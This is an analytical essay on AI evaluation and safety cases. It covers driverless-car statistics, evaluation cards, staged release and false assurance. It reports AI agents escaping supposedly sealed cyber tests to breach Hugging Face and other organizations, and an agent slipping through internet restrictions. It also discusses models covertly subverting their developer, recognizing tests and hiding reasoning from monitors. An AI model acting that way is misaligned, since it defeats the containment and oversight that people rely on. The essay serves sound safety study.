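In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation in an environment it believed was sealed off from the outside world. Over three days, its agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not discover until July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

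The M16's tests left out conditions that soldiers later faced. This evaluation had the opposite fault, because it included part of the real world without the testers' knowledge. OpenAI described its earlier priorities and its new rules in August, and added more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, investigated from outside, and the numbers below come from METR's report.

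| What OpenAI assumed | What proved false | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| The test was sealed off | Agents reached another company's live systems | It cut the systems that train its most advanced models off from the internet |
| Agents in the test were isolated from each other | About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack | It regularly has its strongest models try to get past its barriers |
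| Training runs and internal use were the riskiest work to monitor | The breach happened in an evaluation | It applies its strictest security to all cyber-related work and monitors more settings |

OpenAI itself states the third assumption when it says it had considered training and internal use "the highest-risk" work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and early evidence that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities as reasons for the pause.

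Anthropic made a similar mistake. At the end of July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organizations, some as early as April, during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. Two companies had therefore trusted the same kind of barrier, which fits Downer's idea of an epistemic accident. But the belief that the barrier would hold was not very well founded, because OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking ability and so had an obvious reason to ask whether they could escape the test environment.

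One round of repair was not enough. In September, in a much smaller breach, an agent used a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Aviation also needed decades of such corrections to build its record.

Unlike aviation investigators, who have legal powers, outside investigators of AI companies depend on an invitation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies largely control what outsiders see and publish. Both companies have promised to admit "embedded evaluators," outside experts who work inside the company. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner. Some evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

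### How far must a driverless car drive?

Driverless cars are the AI systems with the best data on exposure, the number of chances they have had to fail. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they killed no more people than human drivers do. Americans were then dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet without a single death would need to drive

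ln 20 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. To estimate the death rate to within 20% either way, researchers would need about 96 deaths, because 1.96 ÷ √96 is 0.2. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

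Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers need fewer miles to study them. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, compared 7.14 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver with a benchmark for human drivers. Its cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, and the human benchmark was 2.78. That is about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Over the same distance, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.08 deaths, so the study provided almost no evidence about deaths.

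By the end of September 2025, Waymo's fleet had driven about 127 million miles, and the company reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than its benchmark for human drivers. At the national rate for human drivers, about 1.4 deaths would be expected over that distance, so even zero deaths would have been weak evidence about the fleet's death rate.

Waymo's record also includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo seems not to have been at fault, but the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so leaving this one out would favor Waymo. Including it raises the required distance in RAND's calculation from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

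### What the numbers have to match

Public records of driverless cars are easy to misread. California long required companies to report how often a test driver took over from the software, but a company that tests on quiet suburban roads may have fewer takeovers than a better one that tests downtown. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports, but some are incomplete or duplicated, and they don't include the miles driven. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that such data are useful for monitoring but can't support comparisons by themselves. They propose an "evaluation contract," a set of five requirements that must be met before anyone uses operating data to compare systems. The table applies these requirements to the claim that driverless cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

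| Requirement | For the driverless claim |
|---|---|
| The outcome measures the capability in question | Count injuries, not takeovers |
| The exposure is known | Divide by miles driven without a human driver |
| The conditions match | Compare the same cities, road types and weather |
| The way events enter the data is known | Allow for minor crashes that human drivers never report |
| Outsiders can examine the comparison | Say who held the data and who chose the benchmark |

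Waymo's study measures exposure well because the company knows exactly how far its cars have driven. The main doubt about the study is that the company with this access also has an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues would not exclude companies from such studies, because outsiders often can't do them. They suggest open methods, outside audits and independent repetition.

When a fleet enters a new city, its safety record from other cities may not match the new conditions. Suppose a fleet has 0.4 injury crashes per million miles over 100 million miles in familiar cities, then 4 in its first million miles in a snowy city. Its overall rate rises only from 0.40 to 0.44, although its rate in the snowy city is ten times as high. Analyzing the new city separately reveals the difference, but a million miles is too few to show whether the fleet is less safe than human drivers there. A fleet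 exactly as safe as the human benchmark of 2.78 injury crashes per million miles would have about a 30% chance of four or more in its first million.

Miles driven before a software update may not be evidence of how safe the new version is. If a fleet drives two million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, each version drives 12 million miles. Human drivers would have about 33 injury crashes over that distance but only 0.13 deaths. The company can therefore check each version's injury rate, but no version will drive far enough to check its death rate. To combine the miles of successive versions, the company has to argue that each update didn't change the relevant behavior, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. It can run the new software on recorded drives, but the other drivers in a recording can't react to anything the new software does differently.

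### Evaluation cards and trials with real users

Chatbots have no obvious unit of use comparable to a mile of driving, and reports of their test results often omit how the tests were run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common record that combines information about the benchmark, the model and the test run, so that readers can trace a score back to what it measured. For example, they can see that a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" refers to a subset, MATH-500.

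Each card also flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores that come only from the developer, and scores that aren't comparable. When Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 published results, 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. When several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time.

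A card can keep readers from comparing two scores that mean different things. Someone still has to observe real users to learn whether either score predicts performance in real use, because a developer could fill in every field of the card for a test that resembles nothing its customers do.

Randomized trials, like the ones on medical advice and on novices in a laboratory, can check an evaluation's relevance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for running them well. Under these guidelines, researchers should keep the model's version fixed and check whether people in the control group are secretly using AI. If a fifth of the control group gets the full benefit that way, the trial will understate the effect by a fifth. Researchers should also use a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 when claiming a new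 effect, which requires about 70% more participants if all else is equal.

Such trials are expensive and take months, and the company may have replaced the model by the time they finish. They make most sense for studying human behavior that changes slowly, such as whether patients leave out important symptoms when they describe an illness.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can also treat early use as a test by releasing a system to a few people, watching closely, and widening access only if nothing serious goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model that could work on one task for a long time and found that it misbehaved in ways earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations, and added a monitor that could stop a session and alert the user.

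Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and reviewers judged the missed ones to be minor. This check is sensible, but it is easier to pass than a test on other kinds of failure would be, because OpenAI designed the safeguards after seeing these failures.

Staged release requires a way to notice failures, a way to withdraw the system, and a first group that resembles later users. A company's own engineers are a poor stand-in for the public. An early stage may also include too few sessions to rule out rare failures. If 10,000 sessions pass without a serious failure, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below three in 10,000. A rate just under that limit would still produce about 3,000 serious failures in ten million sessions after a wider release.

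### Safety cases

Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to write down the steps between a test result and a conclusion about use, so a critic can see where the argument assumes, without proof, that the test conditions resemble real use.

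OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposed that developers write structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star," though it admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

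The proposal covers training rather than release. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes it as asking developers to train models not to exploit flaws in their tasks, to contain the models, and to monitor them live. Developers should also track how often a model recognizes a test, and set levels at which further work must stop. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the proposal, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The run would pause automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time.

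Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company already wrote such cases before training runs it expected to increase capability significantly, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He added that earlier safety policies had focused on finished models. The Hugging Face incident supports this change, because the agents did their damage during a test.

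Outsiders still have trouble checking a safety case. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that nobody outside a company can confirm that the model in the safety case is the one the public uses, or that the published record of a test is complete. If the two models differ, the argument may be sound but apply to a model the public doesn't use.

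### One claim, premise by premise

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the plan but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo divides the question into four claims, which can serve as the premises of a small safety case concluding that a given model will not covertly undermine OpenAI during internal use.

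*Training did not reward subversion.* Assessors can look for tasks in which a model got a higher score by deceiving its graders. Finding none makes the premise more plausible, but a model may still learn a habit from tasks that look harmless. The training run described earlier suggests this can happen, since the model came to recognize alignment tests that its training had never included.

The premise that strong tests do not provoke subversion is the most exposed to the problem of relevance, because it requires assessors to project from invented scenarios to office work. It also fails if the model behaves well only when it detects a likely test, so assessors would need evidence on whether it does.

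*The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.* This evidence comes from the same setting the conclusion is about, so it requires less extrapolation. But it covers only what employees have asked for so far. If OpenAI later lets the model manage the company's security systems, this record will provide little evidence about how the model will behave in that role.

The record of internal use is informative only if the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Suppose the monitors flag no attempts in a million sessions. If they would catch 90% of attempts, OpenAI can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3.3 per million sessions. If they would catch only 1%, that limit rises to about 300 per million. To estimate the share they catch, assessors can tell a model to attempt something covert and check how often the monitors flag it. But a model acting on instructions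 may be easier to catch than one that hides its reasoning without being told to.

The four premises therefore don't support the conclusion independently, because a model that could recognize tests and hide its reasoning would undermine three of them at once. Apollo's assessment is valuable partly because it lets readers see this dependence. Apollo also plans to list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

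### False assurance

A safety case can make people more confident without making them better informed. In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call a safety activity "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. They looked for such activities in the records of four disasters and near-disasters.

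In 2006, the maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion battery drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit and concluded from this single test that a short in one cell would not spread or start a fire. The safety assessment estimated that a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight-hours. Two batteries failed in the aircraft's first 52,000 flight-hours, a rate of one in 26,000, which is nearly 400,000 times the claimed limit. Boeing and the FAA had both reviewed the analysis without finding the mistake. The maker also scanned each battery for defects, but at a resolution too coarse to show them.

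A long assessment can also miss the cause of a failure. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, analysts had written a 472-page risk assessment of the control system for its blowout preventer, the device that should have sealed the well. According to a later investigation, the device failed because the drill pipe had buckled, which the assessment hadn't considered.

In other cases the test worked and people explained away its result. On Deepwater Horizon, pressure readings showed that the cement seal in the well had failed, but the crew attributed them to a harmless "bladder effect." During the space shuttle *Columbia*'s last flight in 2003, a computer model predicted dangerous damage to the wing. Engineers thought the model was too pessimistic and judged the damage acceptable. They had doubts, but these faded as the result passed up to the managers.

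Rae and Alexander picked cases in which something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often safety work misleads people. They also blame how people carry out a particular activity, not the technique itself. Their objection therefore counts more against badly made safety cases than against safety cases in general. The objection is still serious for AI, because a company writes the safety case for a model it wants to use, and few outsiders can check it.

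Deciding in advance what result would stop the work is a good defense against explaining that result away afterward, as happened with the bladder effect. The blocking levels, vetoes and automatic pauses in OpenAI's proposal all set such conditions in advance. These measures don't help when the case leaves out the relevant hazard, as the case for the blowout preventer did. To catch such omissions, a company can pay people to look for flaws in the argument and record how often they find one, since approval from reviewers who have never changed a decision means little.

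By that standard, dropping GPT-6.1 Astra is modest evidence in OpenAI's favor, because a test result changed an expensive plan. But Altman treated it as an ordinary product decision, since users would not have liked the model. A model that customers loved and only the safety team distrusted would be a harder case.

### When one failure is too many

Monitoring, staged release and investigation all depend on people being able to survive the first failure and learn from it. People can do that after a wrong answer or a stopped taxi, and they could after the Hugging Face breach, but they could not if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic or permanently escaped human control.

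One reply is that disasters usually share causes with less harmful breaches, so companies can study those breaches and fix the causes, as aviation investigators do with near misses. This helps, but each breach could itself have been a disaster. If one breach in 200 would end in disaster, a company that learns from ten breaches has run about a 5% risk of one. A disaster whose cause isn't shared with any smaller breach may also come without warning.

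Developers can also test the safeguards instead of waiting for harm to occur. OpenAI, for example, can find out whether a model gets past a barrier without letting it escape, provided that another barrier is in place behind the one being tested. This works better for testing containment than for testing a model's intentions, because a model might behave differently when it is tested, whereas a barrier doesn't.

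The remaining option is to keep a safety margin by not building systems much more capable than the safeguards can handle. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits of this kind, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Before building more powerful systems, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behavior. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

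Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but two models that predict text equally well might differ in how much of their reasoning they write down, and therefore in how easily people can monitor them. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and developers would have to argue for the relevance of those as well.
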